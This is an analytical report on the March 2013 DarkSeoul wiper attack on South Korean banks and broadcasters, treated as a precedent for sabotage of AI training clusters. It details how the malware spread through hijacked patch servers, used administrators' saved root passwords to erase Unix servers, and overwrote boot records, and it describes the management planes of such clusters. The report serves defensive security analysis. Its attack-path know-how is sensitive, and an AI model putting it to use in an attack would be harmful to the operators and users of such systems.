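# The 2013 DarkSeoul wiper attack as a precedent for destructive attacks on AI training clusters

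## The March 2013 attack and the parts of an AI training cluster

The DarkSeoul cyberattack hit three South Korean television broadcasters (KBS, MBC and YTN) and three banks (Shinhan, Nonghyup and Jeju) on 20 March 2013. At about 2 p.m., malware overwrote data that computers need to start, and machines went down at all six companies. Cash machines stopped working. Office computers at the broadcasters froze, though KBS stayed on the air, according to PBS's *South Korea Hit Hard by Massive Cyber Attack* (2013). DefenceTalk reported that the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), which announced the results of the official investigation that April, counted about 48,700 damaged machines, including PCs, cash machines and servers.

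PBS estimated that 30,000 computers were affected. The press reports do not explain why this differs from KISA's figure, which is backed by the investigation. For individual victims, *Make Troy, Not War* (Yang, 2014) lists 5,000 staff computers at KBS, 800 at MBC and 500 at YTN, along with 57 branches of Shinhan, 30 branches of Nonghyup and half of Nonghyup's cash machines. The broadcasters' computers total 6,300, so if Yang's figures and KISA's are both right, most of the damaged machines belonged to financial firms. Two insurance companies were also affected, according to Daily NK's *Banking and Media Hit by Hackers*, and a fourth bank, Woori, fended off an attack at around the same time.

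By 11 am the day after the attack, the banks had restored their operations except at some Nonghyup branches, according to *FSC Response to Cyberattack on Bank Servers* (2013), a notice from South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission. PBS reported that the banks' systems were back in two days, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported several days of trouble with financial services. All three accounts may be true, since a bank can reopen its counters before rebuilding every damaged computer.

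South Korean investigators blamed the attack on the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean military intelligence agency. North Korea's army denied the accusation, according to Inquirer's *NKorea denies cyberattack on SKorean companies*. The name DarkSeoul, in its narrow sense, means the events of 20 March 2013, but writers also use it for the malware, the group behind the attack and, more loosely, that group's attacks on South Korea since 2009.

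### How a wiper disables a computer

A wiper is malware meant to make data or machines permanently unusable, because the attacker's goal is the loss itself. Ransomware also makes data unusable, by encrypting it, but the attacker offers to sell the victim the key.

The 2013 malware wiped the master boot record "and other files", according to *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013), a summary that analysts at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. The master boot record is a tiny area at the start of a hard disk. It holds a short program and a table of up to four entries showing where each partition, or section of the disk, begins.

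Microsoft's *Initial Startup Process* and *Master Boot Record* describe the fixed order in which a computer of that period started. Each stage had only the information needed to find the next. The BIOS, the software built into the motherboard, first tested the hardware. It then read the master boot record from the first disk into memory and passed control to the short program there. That program used the partition table to find where the active partition began, then loaded the partition's first sector. The code in that sector started the operating system.

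The master boot record takes up one 512-byte sector of a disk that may hold hundreds of billions of bytes. Overwriting it stops the boot process at the first step, because the BIOS has no valid program to run and the table that gave the location of the operating system is gone. In *A theory on the South Korean attacks*, written on the day of the attack, Blasco (2013) called the malware "a very simple piece of code" and noted that it left machines unable to start after a reboot. A computer that is already running has its operating system in memory, so the damage shows only at the next restart.

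Files can survive the loss of a disk's boot record. *Disk Wipe* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes wiping a disk's structure from wiping its contents, and notes that attackers may do both. If only the structure is wiped, a technician may be able to rebuild the record and recover the files. The South Korean victims were worse off because the malware also overwrote other data.

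The details of start-up have changed since 2013. Newer disks commonly use a different layout, the GUID Partition Table (GPT), and newer motherboards start through different built-in software. Wipers can still use the technique, however. MITRE lists a later wiper, CaddyWiper, that destroys both the old boot record and the GPT. MITRE also lists Linux, which large computing clusters usually run, among the systems open to this kind of attack.

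### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms by which of three properties an attacker damages. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or receive information. A thief who copies a bank's customer records breaks it, but the day after the attack the Financial Services Commission knew of no such leak. Integrity means that information stays correct. An intruder who raises a salary in the payroll file breaks it, even though every record is still there and opens normally. Availability means that people can get and use information when they need it. The March 2013 attack damaged availability when it put cash machines out of service.

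The definitions differ on how to classify destroyed data. Cawthra and colleagues place the improper destruction of information under integrity, and US federal law, as published by GovInfo, uses the same wording. MITRE, however, classes disk wiping as an attack on availability. MITRE's classification is more useful for a training cluster, because an operator will notice an erased disk quickly but may never notice an altered one. Using "integrity" for data that someone has changed and left in place, and "availability" for data or machines that no longer work, separates the two problems.

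Attacks on availability also vary widely in the harm they do. An attacker can flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, but the site recovers when the flood ends. After a wiper has run, somebody has to reinstall software, restore data or replace hardware. In the sense that matters for DarkSeoul, an attack is destructive if it makes this kind of repair necessary.

### What happens in a training run

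A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and some developers publish their weights for that purpose. When a developer keeps its weights secret, the file that holds them is the main target for thieves. Copying data out of the owner's systems without permission is called exfiltration.

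A training run is the process that produces the weights. It begins with more or less random values and repeats one step a very large number of times. In each step the accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that are good at this kind of arithmetic, take different portions of the training data and measure how far the model's predictions miss. For every weight they compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same correction:

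new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each correction. Suppose, for illustration, that four machines each hold a weight of 1.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and their gradients are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The average gradient is 0.3, so the correction is 0.03 and every machine starts the next step with a weight of 1.47. If the fourth machine fails before it sends its gradient, the other three cannot compute the four-machine average. They can wait, or the software can drop the missing machine and regroup, but they cannot each continue alone, because their weights would diverge and they would soon be training different models.

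Real clusters do this across tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft released for public comment in July 2026. Machines training the largest models also depend on each other because the weights do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so different machines hold different parts of the same model. Office PCs are not tied together this way, and when one failed at KBS, the PC on the next desk could keep working. In a training cluster, Guo and Tomlinson point out, a single machine failing can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

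Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in these centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, while large training runs last weeks or months. Software can often recover by recomputing only the part of a step that a failed machine lost. The more general protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state from which training can resume. It contains the weights, the position in the training data and the optimizer state, which is a running record of past gradients that most training methods use to size the next correction. After a serious failure, the operator loads the latest checkpoint and loses the work done since. Engineers designed these protections for breakdowns, and they may not work against an attacker who also targets the checkpoints.

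### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones, adapting a scheme NIST drew up for scientific supercomputers.

Training takes place in the computing zone, which consists of servers, or nodes, most with several accelerators each. Very fast memory beside each accelerator holds the weights and gradients during a run and loses its contents when the power goes off. One kind of high-speed link connects the accelerators within a rack, and another connects the racks. A run needs this network as much as it needs the chips, because the network lets the accelerators work as a single machine.

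The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models, all of which must survive a power cut. Raw data such as text, images and video usually sits in object storage, a comparatively cheap system that can grow to exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Faster file systems supply data to the accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson note that training data can be expensive to collect and maintain, so replacing lost data would take more than downloading it again.

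Users and administrators log in through the access zone, where dedicated machines also transfer datasets in and out. If the centre serves finished models to customers, their requests enter through the same zone, and a gateway routes them to the right servers. Guo and Tomlinson consider this zone more exposed than its counterpart in a scientific supercomputer because more traffic crosses it.

Administrators control the rest of the cluster from the management zone, where they configure the nodes, set up storage and networks, decide who may log in, and watch for faults and intrusions. NIST's scheme for supercomputers also puts the job scheduler, which decides which machines work on which task, in this zone. Guo and Tomlinson describe the management zone in an AI data centre as working similarly. Slurm is a common scheduler in clusters built like supercomputers, while Kubernetes, which deploys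 and runs software across many machines, has spread in virtualised clusters.

One part of the management system, the baseboard management controller (BMC), sits physically outside the management zone, on the motherboard of each compute and storage node. It is a small processor that works even when the node's operating system is down. Administrators can use it to switch the node on and off remotely, change how it starts, and install new firmware, the low-level software stored on the hardware itself. The BMCs connect to the management zone over a separate network. With them, technicians don't have to walk to the rack each time one of several thousand servers hangs. But they also give whoever controls them access to each machine at a level beneath the operating system, which most security software does not monitor.

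The systems that install software on, configure, schedule and restart the other machines are commonly called the management plane. It corresponds roughly to NIST's management zone plus the BMCs. Most large organisations have one in some form, as did the South Korean companies. After the attack, US-CERT warned that intruders could take over such centralised services, including those that distribute software updates, and use them to bypass every other safeguard.

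Guo and Tomlinson deliberately exclude the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff from their four zones, leaving them to a companion effort. A destructive attacker could target any of these, but the 2013 attack reached its victims through their computers, so that route offers the closest comparison with a training cluster.

### Two questions

US-CERT described the design of the 2013 malware as "low sophistication – high damage". It judged that the malware as packaged posed a low risk to American infrastructure, because its makers had written it for particular South Korean targets, but that the ideas behind it "would likely succeed in many common enterprise environments".

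The first question is whether the March 2013 attack is a sound precedent for sabotage of the clusters that train frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), since a training cluster is not obviously a common enterprise environment. A cluster is centrally managed, as the South Korean networks were, and it depends far more than they did on all of its machines working at once. But its hardware and software differ from those of a bank's office PCs, and its operators already plan for constant failure.

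The second question is whether defending a cluster against destruction calls for different measures than defending its weights against theft. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building's network, preferably unnoticed. Someone who wants to wreck a training run doesn't need to take anything out, and can accept discovery once the damage is done. The measures developers have taken to keep their weights from being copied may therefore also protect against destruction, or may do so only partly or hardly at all.

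## How the 2013 wiper reached and erased its targets

### Nine months inside the networks

The intruders had access to the victims' networks long before 20 March 2013. South Korean investigators found more than 1,500 intrusions from six computers since June 2012, according to the news site North Korea Tech. They also identified 76 pieces of malware from the attack, only a few of which erased disks.

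McAfee, an American security company, worked out when the attackers compiled some of the malware, turning its source code into files that can run. According to extracts from its report in HumanIPO, on 26 January 2013 they compiled a remote-access trojan, which lets an outsider operate a computer from a distance, and on 31 January they compiled the component that wiped boot records. On 20 March, the day of the attack, they compiled the dropper, which unpacks and starts other malware carried inside it.

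Analysts at Dell SecureWorks, a second security company, obtained one dropper and three wipers. Their *Wiper Malware Threat Analysis* gives the dropper's time stamp as 13:07 Korean time, 53 minutes before computers began to fail. Attackers can forge such stamps, as the analysts note, but 13:07 fits the course of events.

The intrusions began in June 2012, so the January trojan was probably not the attackers' first tool. *Tracing the Lineage of DarkSeoul* (Martin, 2015) compared the published analyses and suggested that the trojan gave the attackers more than a month to explore the networks, find the patch management servers and get logins for them. *Experts suspect North behind SKorea computer crash* (Kim, 2013), published on the day of the attack, quoted the head of a Seoul security firm who thought the attack had taken at least one to six months to plan. The investigators' later findings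 suggest that planning took close to six months or longer.

### The route through the patch management servers

The samples that Dell SecureWorks examined could not spread by themselves, so the attackers put the dropper on tens of thousands of machines through the victims' patch management servers, which send software updates to every computer in an organisation. All six companies ran management products from South Korean security firms such as AhnLab and Hauri, according to *The 3.20 Cyber Attack in South Korea*, an analysis by the Japanese internet provider IIJ.

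After gaining control of such a server, the attackers placed a file on it that looked like an ordinary update, according to The Register's *South Korea data-wipe malware spread by patching system* (2013). The server then distributed the file like any other update. Martin points out that these products install software with system-level rights, the highest on a Windows computer, so users did not have to click on anything and did not see the installation.

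Accounts differ on how the attackers got control. AhnLab first said, in a statement carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, that the attackers had used stolen user names and passwords in some of the attacks and had not used a security hole in any AhnLab server or product. On 29 March, AhnLab reported that the attackers had exploited a flaw in one victim's version of its management software that let them skip the login. IIJ cites this announcement, whose Korean title refers to Nonghyup. Martin still gave only the stolen-password account in 2015. AhnLab had no interest in finding a fault in its own product, so its later finding deserves more weight for that victim. The attackers may well have used stolen passwords against other victims.

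IIJ mentions reports that some victims received the malware through a system other than these management products. Martin suggests that the attackers may have used the trojan to distribute it where they had no patch server to take over.

Several early explanations turned out to be wrong. The security firm Fortinet announced that hackers had broken into an antivirus company's servers and planted the malware there, then withdrew the claim the same evening. South Korean officials traced the attack to an internet address they thought was in China, but it belonged to Nonghyup, according to The Register. Suspicion also fell on LG Uplus, a network provider, but officials pointed out that the victims did not all use the same provider, according to Brentphone's *Major computer network meltdown* (2013), a reposted news article.

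Fortinet's mistake matters for judging how far the attack could have spread. If the attackers had controlled the vendor's servers, they might have reached every customer that took updates from those servers. They instead took over servers inside the victims' networks, so they could reach only the computers that each server managed and had to repeat the work at each company.

### From a Windows PC to the Unix servers

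The dropper that Dell SecureWorks analysed contained a Windows wiper, a script for erasing Unix machines, and compressed copies of two legitimate tools for logging in to remote servers and copying files to them. An icon inside the dropper identified it as "AutoServerCrasher, Version 1.0", which suggests that its makers wanted to attack servers as well as office PCs.

Unix is a family of operating systems, including Linux, that many organisations use for their servers. The fake update was a Windows program and could not run on these servers, so the dropper reached them using passwords that administrators had saved on their own PCs.

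Administrators usually control Unix servers remotely through SSH, an encrypted login protocol. Programs such as mRemote and SecureCRT can save each server's address, user name and password. The dropper searched all the user folders it could open for the files where these two programs store these details. It picked out SSH logins with saved passwords for root, the Unix account with unrestricted rights. Then it used each login to copy the script to the server and run it.

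The script checked whether it was running on Linux, AIX, Solaris or HP-UX, then used a routine written for that system. According to Dell SecureWorks, it overwrote certain partitions with zeros and deleted critical system directories. IIJ found that it did one or both, depending on the system. Martin, citing AhnLab, reports that it overwrote the first 10 to 81 megabytes of each partition. That is a small part of a server's disk, but file systems commonly keep records there that the computer needs to find the rest of the data.

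SonicWall's *Cyberattacks targeting South Korean Banks and Media* (2013) reports that the script also wiped any mounted shares, which are storage areas on other machines that a server uses as if they were its own disks. A company that kept its backups on such a share could have lost them along with the originals. US-CERT advised organisations to back up critical systems daily, keep copies offline and practise restoring from them.

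This part of the attack required no flaw in Unix. The server received the correct password from a PC that normally connected to it, so the login would have looked much like an administrator's. The dropper did not need to send the passwords to the attackers, and Dell SecureWorks found that it neither sent them nor saved them to disk.

An administrator's PC could therefore be far more useful to the attackers than any other. For example, if an administrator had saved root logins for 200 servers, the attackers could erase the PC and all 200 servers by running the dropper on the PC alone. The published totals combine PCs and servers, so it is unclear how many Unix machines the attackers destroyed this way.

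SonicWall and Martin both place the Unix stage before the Windows wiping. This order made sense because the dropper needed a working PC to log in to the servers. Only one of the three dropper variants that Martin describes carried the Unix script, so not every infected PC could damage the servers.

### Three Windows wipers

The three Windows wipers had the same file size, 24,576 bytes, and worked in much the same way. Dell SecureWorks found the following differences.

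| | Wiper A | Wiper B | Wiper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began erasing | Immediately | At 14:00 on 20 March 2013, or at once if started later | Immediately |
| Check for AhnLab's antivirus log | Stopped if the log existed | None | Prepared the log's location but never checked it |
| Text written over boot records | PRINCPES | HASTATI. | PR!NCPES |
| Text written over drives | PRINCIPES | HASTATI. | PR!NCPES |

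*Hastati* and *principes* were the first two battle lines of the Roman army. Dell SecureWorks speculated that the absence of the third, the *triarii*, might point to a further phase of the attack, but its analysts had no sample to support this.

#### The timer

Wiper B kept checking the computer's clock, sleeping between checks, until 14:00. IIJ also reports samples set for 15:00, and attributes the simultaneous failures at several organisations to such timers. Timers can't be the whole explanation, because Wipers A and C did not wait. The dropper time-stamped 13:07 carried Wiper A, so if the attackers wanted it to strike at 14:00, they must have timed its release themselves.

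One suggestion at the time was to protect computers that still worked by setting their clocks to a date before 20 March. That could hold off Wiper B, but Dell SecureWorks warned that some variants ignored the clock.

#### The antivirus check

US-CERT called the technical reporting on the attack "varied and inconsistent", and sources disagree, for example, about what the malware did when it found AhnLab's antivirus software. According to Dell SecureWorks, the dropper looked for a log file that the software created during installation, and started the Windows wiper only if the file was missing. IIJ analysed its own samples and found the same. Martin reports instead that if the file was there, the malware shut down the antivirus software and then launched the wiper.

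The two direct examinations of the code are more convincing than Martin's later summary, which also misdates the attack to April. If they are right, attackers who were sending malware through AhnLab's management software spared some computers that had AhnLab's antivirus. This is puzzling, but the attackers may have wanted to avoid detection. The unused file location in Wiper C looks like a remnant of the same check, which suggests that the makers adapted one program several times.

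All three wipers also shut down one AhnLab program and one Hauri program. Dell SecureWorks associates both with antivirus software, but IIJ identifies the AhnLab program as the Policy Agent, part of AhnLab's management product. If IIJ is right, the wiper may have cut computers off from the server that had delivered it, making it harder for administrators to use that server to send a fix.

#### The overwriting and the restart

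The wipers overwrote the master boot record on each of the first ten physical disks attached to a computer, along with the volume boot records at the start of the partitions. SonicWall found that the malware overwrote 480 of the master boot record's 512 bytes. The startup program takes up the first 446 bytes, and the partition table comes next. If the malware wrote from the beginning of the record, it destroyed the program and the first two of the table's four entries.

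The malware then erased the drives, including USB sticks and other removable storage. Dell SecureWorks found that it used two methods. On Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003, it wrote directly to the drive without regard to individual files. On Windows Vista and later versions, it overwrote files one by one and then deleted the folders, except for three that hold Windows, installed programs and their data. Sparing those folders probably kept the computer running while the wiper worked. According to Kim, KBS employees told reporters that they had watched files disappear from their computers.

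The malware did not have time to overwrite every byte of a large disk. IIJ found that it restarted Windows after five minutes. At 100 megabytes per second, overwriting a 500-gigabyte disk would take about 83 minutes, and five minutes would be enough for only 30 gigabytes.

The March 2013 wiper erased data at intervals of 5.3 megabytes. It could damage places all over a disk by skipping most of what lay between them, but this left more for specialists to recover. AhnLab's *ASEC Report 2013 Annual Report* notes that malware in a later attack, on 25 June 2013, used intervals of 524 kilobytes, and describes the tighter spacing as one of several changes that made analysis and recovery harder.

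The damage stayed hidden until the restart caused an outage. According to Martin, the malware waited five minutes and then immediately ordered the restart. This reconciles IIJ's five minutes with Dell SecureWorks' description of the restart as immediate, which seem to conflict.

Dell SecureWorks found no function in the wipers for stealing information or for letting the attackers back in. The dropper had no channel to the attackers either. IIJ concluded that the attackers must have used other malware to get into the networks. The erasing tools thus fit the purpose given in AhnLab's *ASEC Report Vol.42* (2013) of stopping computers from working and destroying data. The attackers may have copied data with other tools in the months before, but this cannot be determined from the erasing tools.

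### The first three hours

Dell SecureWorks reproduces a timeline of the response from the newspaper DongA.

| Time on 20 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:15 | Broadcasters and banks notice unusual activity on their systems |
| 14:22 | The Korea Communications Commission and KISA receive a report |
| 14:29 | Both begin coordinating with the National Cyber Security Center and the police |
| 14:37 | Investigators begin on-site analysis |
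| 14:50 | President Park Geun-hye orders a quick recovery and a full investigation |
| 15:00 | The government raises its internet security level |
| 15:05 | Authorities ask internet providers, mobile operators and antivirus companies to report anything abnormal |
| 15:30 | Internet providers report normal traffic |
| 16:15 | The Korea Communications Commission announces that malware may be responsible |
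| 16:21 | An antivirus company obtains a sample |
| 17:00 | KISA confirms that the incident is confined to South Korea |

Officials were coordinating within half an hour of the first failures, which is fast for an incident at several companies. But the wiper took only minutes, and more than two hours passed before an antivirus company had a sample. The normal traffic at 15:30 is unsurprising because the patch servers distributed the malware inside the victims' own networks, where an internet provider would not see it.

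Security companies and the government produced a removal tool within about a day. It could save an infected computer if the wiper had not yet run, for example because its timer was set for later. Dell SecureWorks noted that once the malware had destroyed the boot record and the computer had shut down, the victim could no longer start it to use the tool.

According to the Financial Services Commission, KISA also temporarily shut down servers that supplied antivirus updates, in case of further attacks. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed a normal way of getting protection to computers that still worked.

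### Lost services and the cost of recovery

The figure of 30,000 damaged computers was probably an early count. Dell SecureWorks attributes it to a government announcement, and Martin notes that later reports put the number at 45,000 to 50,000, in line with KISA's count. Dell SecureWorks also lists Woori Bank among the affected companies, although according to other reports the bank fended off the attack. Both accounts could be right if the attackers reached Woori but failed to interrupt its services.

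Shinhan suffered the clearest loss of banking services. All its transactions stalled, according to Business Standard, and Kim reports that the bank's systems, including online banking and cash machines, were down for two hours. At Nonghyup, computers froze at the head office and some branches, but internet and mobile banking continued. Some bank customers could not pay by card, and a Starbucks in central Seoul asked for cash while people queued at cash machines that were not working. Shinhan and Nonghyup kept their branches open until 6 p.m. to deal with the problems, Daily NK reports.

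Computers at KBS and MBC were still down about seven hours after the attack, but both broadcasters stayed on the air. KISA said YTN also had trouble with its broadcasting servers, but YTN's news programmes still showed the newsroom's computers shutting down. Government agencies, power plants and transport systems reported no damage.

In Brentphone's *Cyberattacks send banks scrambling* (2013), a reposted newspaper article, the head of South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service said that the banks' and insurers' networks were back after two hours, "faster than precedents". *Analysis of the 2013.3.20 South Korea APT Attack* (2013) reports significant disruption to banking and broadcasting for at least a day. According to IIJ, the joint response team of government, military and private experts announced only on 29 March that all affected systems had been restored. Full repair may therefore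 have taken up to nine days.

A Stanford researcher told Kim that South Korea had taken an earlier attack seriously and made changes to speed up its response, which probably helped keep the 2013 attack from having worse consequences.

The only official estimate of the cost covers the attacks of 20 March and 25 June 2013 together. The damage was 800 billion won (about 750 million US dollars at the article's exchange rate), according to Yonhap News Agency's *Damage from N.K. cyber attacks estimated at 860 bln won* (2013). A lawmaker released the figure, which came from the defence ministry's cyber warfare headquarters. The article gives neither a breakdown nor a method.

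Dividing the entire sum by KISA's 48,700 machines gives about 16 million won, or 15,000 dollars, per machine. This overstates the cost of the March attack, because the sum also covers the June attack. It is also far more than the price of an office PC. Either the June attack accounts for most of the total, or the ministry counted large costs beyond replacement hardware, such as lost business and staff time.

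### The controls that failed

Each company had one system that could install software on a large share of its computers, and those computers accepted whatever it sent as legitimate. Dell SecureWorks concluded that organisations should secure their existing security systems before buying more, and recommended blocking access to patch management servers from outside the company network. Better passwords alone would not have been enough, at least where the attackers could bypass the login.

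The saved root passwords let the malware damage servers as well as PCs. Dell SecureWorks advised companies to forbid remote logins as root. Administrators would then log in with an ordinary account and gain higher rights separately, so a script that had only the first password could not normally overwrite a partition. US-CERT recommended using a central Windows setting to stop desktop computers from storing login credentials. That setting would probably not have removed passwords that administrators had saved in mRemote or SecureCRT, so companies would have had to address those programs separately.

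The mass failures also suggest that the patch servers did not release updates in stages. In a staged rollout, a server sends an update to a small group of computers first, and to the rest only if that group keeps working. KBS had 5,000 staff computers. If its server had sent the fake update to 50 of them and held it back from the rest for a day, wiper A or C would have destroyed those 50 almost at once, and the administrators could have stopped the update before it reached the other 4,950.

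Wiper B would have been harder to catch, because it did nothing before 14:00. If the attackers had released it two days early, the test group could have looked healthy until every other computer had received it too. A one-day delay would still have disrupted any plan to send out a dropper compiled at 13:07 and strike at 14:00. But an intruder with full control of a patch server may be able to switch the delay off, unless the server's administrator cannot remove it alone, for instance because a second person has to approve each wider release from a separate system.

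## Spear phishing, DNS tampering and espionage in the 2013 evidence

The attackers used the patch management servers to reach thousands of computers at once, but they first had to get into the companies' networks. Later accounts often say they did this by spear phishing, or sending deceptive emails to chosen people or organisations. Some add DNS poisoning, which sends people to a false website. The evidence for spear phishing is thin, and there is almost none for DNS poisoning. Writers also commonly describe the attack as the product of a long espionage campaign and blame it on North Korea. The evidence for the link to espionage is strong, and the evidence for North Korea's responsibility is fairly good.

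### Spear phishing

*South Korean Wipers and Spear Phishing E-mails* (Brod, 2013), published five days after the attack, described an archive file that the Finnish security company F-Secure had found. Its name roughly meant "the customer's account history". The program inside had the Internet Explorer icon and a very long file name with two extensions, so a user could easily miss the one that marked it as a program. When opened, it showed a decoy page while trying to download three more files, all with names that made them look like images.

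Brod inferred from the archive's disguise that it had most likely been sent as an email attachment, but did not describe an actual email. The evidence linking it to the wiper was weaker still. The download addresses no longer worked properly, so F-Secure could not see what the program would have installed. It searched its existing samples and found no exact match, only a couple of wiper variants in a similar style. One had a similar image-like file name, and the other had a timer set for 15:00 on 20 March. Brod wrote that "no one knows for sure" how the companies became infected.

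iTnews soon dropped some of this caution in its headline, *South Korean attacks used spear phishing*, though the article quoted the words "most likely". The security blog ZATAZ examined the reported samples one by one and saw no relation between the attack and a sample that F-Secure had tried to link to it.

On 21 March, the Japanese security company Trend Micro (2013) made the more direct claim that the attack had begun with an email disguised as a credit card history for March, and that the attached malware overwrote the boot record. The announcement advertised a product that, according to the company, had detected the email for its customers. It is reasonable evidence that such emails existed and reached some South Korean organisations, but it does not identify any of the six victims as a recipient. In a statement quoted in Digital News Asia's *Korean banks and media agencies under cyber-attack*,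 Trend Micro also described a second route, in which infected websites had led visitors to the malware that wiped boot records.

The dates are a bigger problem, because South Korean investigators traced the intrusions back to June 2012, nine months before the known phishing emails. F-Secure's sample carried the date 17 March 2013, and Martin, citing Trend Micro, places the emails on 19 March. Emails from those last few days could have delivered malware to some additional computers, but they cannot explain how the attackers first got in. The attackers may well have used phishing in 2012, since it is a common way into a network, but neither company's sample dates from then.

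*An In-depth Analysis of a Nation-Sponsored Attack* (Pakshad, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) attributes DarkSeoul's success largely to poor security training and recommends teaching employees to recognise deceptive emails. Such training is sensible anyway, but the evidence is much stronger for failures later in the attack, at the patch management servers and on administrators' PCs.

### DNS poisoning, hosts files and flooding

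When a person types a site's name, the Domain Name System (DNS) translates it into the numerical address that computers use to find the site. A computer usually sends this lookup to a shared server, often one run by its internet provider, and the server saves recent answers for reuse. In DNS poisoning, an attacker inserts a false answer among the saved ones. Until that answer expires, the server returns it to every computer that looks up the name, so a customer who types a bank's name correctly can land on the attacker's copy of the site.

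Pakshad and colleagues write that DNS poisoning "played a crucial role" in the 2013 attack by sending bank customers to fake servers, but neither of the two sources they cite supports this. Martin's study does not mention DNS poisoning. SecurityWeek's *South Korea Cyber Attack Tied to DarkSeoul Crew* describes a different kind of attack on DNS servers, which targeted government websites three months later. Pakshad and colleagues also confuse the two attacks elsewhere. They begin their account with the events of June 2013, and they present a fake copy of the program SimDisk, from the June attack, as part of the infection that led to the wiping.

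#### The banking malware

The claim may also stem partly from malware that redirected bank customers without poisoning DNS. On the day of the attack, Blasco, writing for the security company AlienVault, searched for malware with file names that Korean news reports had connected with the attack. He found a sample that someone in South Korea had submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, two days earlier. The sample cleared the computer's saved DNS answers and added false entries for South Korean banks to the hosts file, a local list of names and addresses.

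Windows checks this file before it queries a DNS server, as the security company Avast explains in *South Korea hit with banking malware using VPN connection* (2014), so a false entry takes effect even if every DNS server returns correct addresses. The malware Avast analysed redirected customers of Nonghyup, Shinhan and other banks to fake sites that requested personal details and the numbers on their security cards. Avast had seen Korean banking malware use the same method before. A sample like Blasco's could therefore have been ordinary fraud that happened to be circulating when the wiper struck.

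The servers behind the banking malware were related to a network of infected websites that Blasco thought had probably compromised thousands of South Korean computers. He suggested, as "only a theory", that the wiper's operators could have bought or rented access to that network, picked out the computers inside banks and broadcasters, and moved through the companies' systems from there.

Cisco (2013), the American network equipment maker, counted a banking trojan among the DarkSeoul samples and suggested that criminals might have wiped the computers to hide thefts from accounts. In February 2013 a journalist had reported a similar diversion, in which attackers flooded banks with traffic to hide fraudulent transfers of $900,000. But Cisco did not report any money missing after the South Korean attack, and its theory does not explain why criminals would wipe the computers of three broadcasters.

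DShield's *Untangling the News from South Korea* (2013) listed that week's wiping, banking malware, website defacements and reported flood of traffic as four separate stories, and warned against linking them without more analysis. Trend Micro also called the wiping one of several independent attacks. The banking malware still seems separate, because it was useful only while its victims' computers kept working.

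#### The attack of 25 June

On 25 June 2013, the anniversary of the start of the Korean War, attackers disrupted South Korean government and news websites. Abendan's *Trend Micro Investigates June 25 Cyber Attacks in South Korea* describes how they used SimDisk, a file-sharing service whose program updated itself automatically. The attackers replaced the installer on the website that supplied the updates, so users received a working copy of SimDisk along with malware that downloaded further components. A similar attack used another program, Songsari.

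According to SecurityWeek, the fake SimDisk program eventually brought in the malware that carried out the flood. From 10 a.m., infected computers repeatedly sent large DNS packets to the primary and backup name servers for many government websites. These two servers hold the sites' official addresses, so once they were overloaded, people could not find the sites unless their computers or internet providers had saved the addresses. The attackers could take down many websites this way without touching the machines that hosted them.

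The June attack also spread differently from the March wiper. SimDisk's own download site let the attackers reach anyone who used the program, the kind of attack Fortinet had wrongly described in March.

The three techniques differ in what the attacker interferes with and in how many people are affected:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Whom it affects | Result | Evidence from 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
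| DNS poisoning | Puts a false answer into a shared DNS server's store | Everyone who asks that server | A false website opens | No support in the two sources cited for it |
| Hosts-file change | Edits a list on one computer | People using that computer | A false website opens | A banking malware sample with an uncertain link to the wiper |
| Flooding of name servers | Sends more traffic than the servers can handle | Anyone without a saved answer | The website cannot be found | The attack on two government name servers on 25 June |

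DNS poisoning and hosts-file changes damage integrity because they replace a correct address with a false one. Flooding damages availability but does not destroy data as a wiper does. None of the three would have erased the computers at the banks and broadcasters.

### Operation Troy

In July 2013 McAfee reported that the people behind the March attack had been spying on South Korea for years. It named the campaign Operation Troy, after a word that recurred in the malware.

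McAfee's researchers started with the remote-access trojan from January 2013, which they had found on several victims' systems. A compiled program can retain the name of the folder in which it was built, and this trojan's folder name included "Make_Troy". McAfee searched its collection for related samples and found a program from 2011 that also had "Troy" in its folder name. According to Martin, one component of this program was essentially identical to components of spying malware from 2009 and 2010. They shared an unusual string of characters and the password for encrypting stolen data. The programmers built new versions in 2012 and early 2013 but kept some of the old code. At least one of the newer programs posed as an AhnLab update.

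The malware searched infected computers for English and Korean military terms such as "army", "corps" and "weapon", and for words like "password". Dark Reading's *Cyberspies Posing As Hacktivists Waged Cyberattacks To Steal South Korean, U.S. Military* reports that the campaign also targeted US forces in Korea.

This is good evidence that the same programmers, or people who shared their code, made tools for both the spying and the March attack. Two unrelated groups would be unlikely to choose the same password and the same arbitrary string, even if they used similar methods. It is less clear what the attackers stole from the banks and broadcasters, since most of McAfee's evidence about theft concerns military information.

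The wiping was also more than the last stage of the espionage. McAfee, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attack on South Korean targets part of a larger cyber-espionage campaign*, found that the attackers had been trying to install a boot-record wiper on their targets since 2009. An attack that July erased data on PCs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New clues emerge after four-year hacking spree in South Korea*.

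The spying tools also remained in use after the March 2013 attack. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *TDrop2 Attacks Suggest Dark Seoul Attackers Return* describes closely related malware, in samples dating back to June 2015, that attackers used against the European transport and logistics sector. The researchers found no destructive functions in those samples, but the malware could download additional components.

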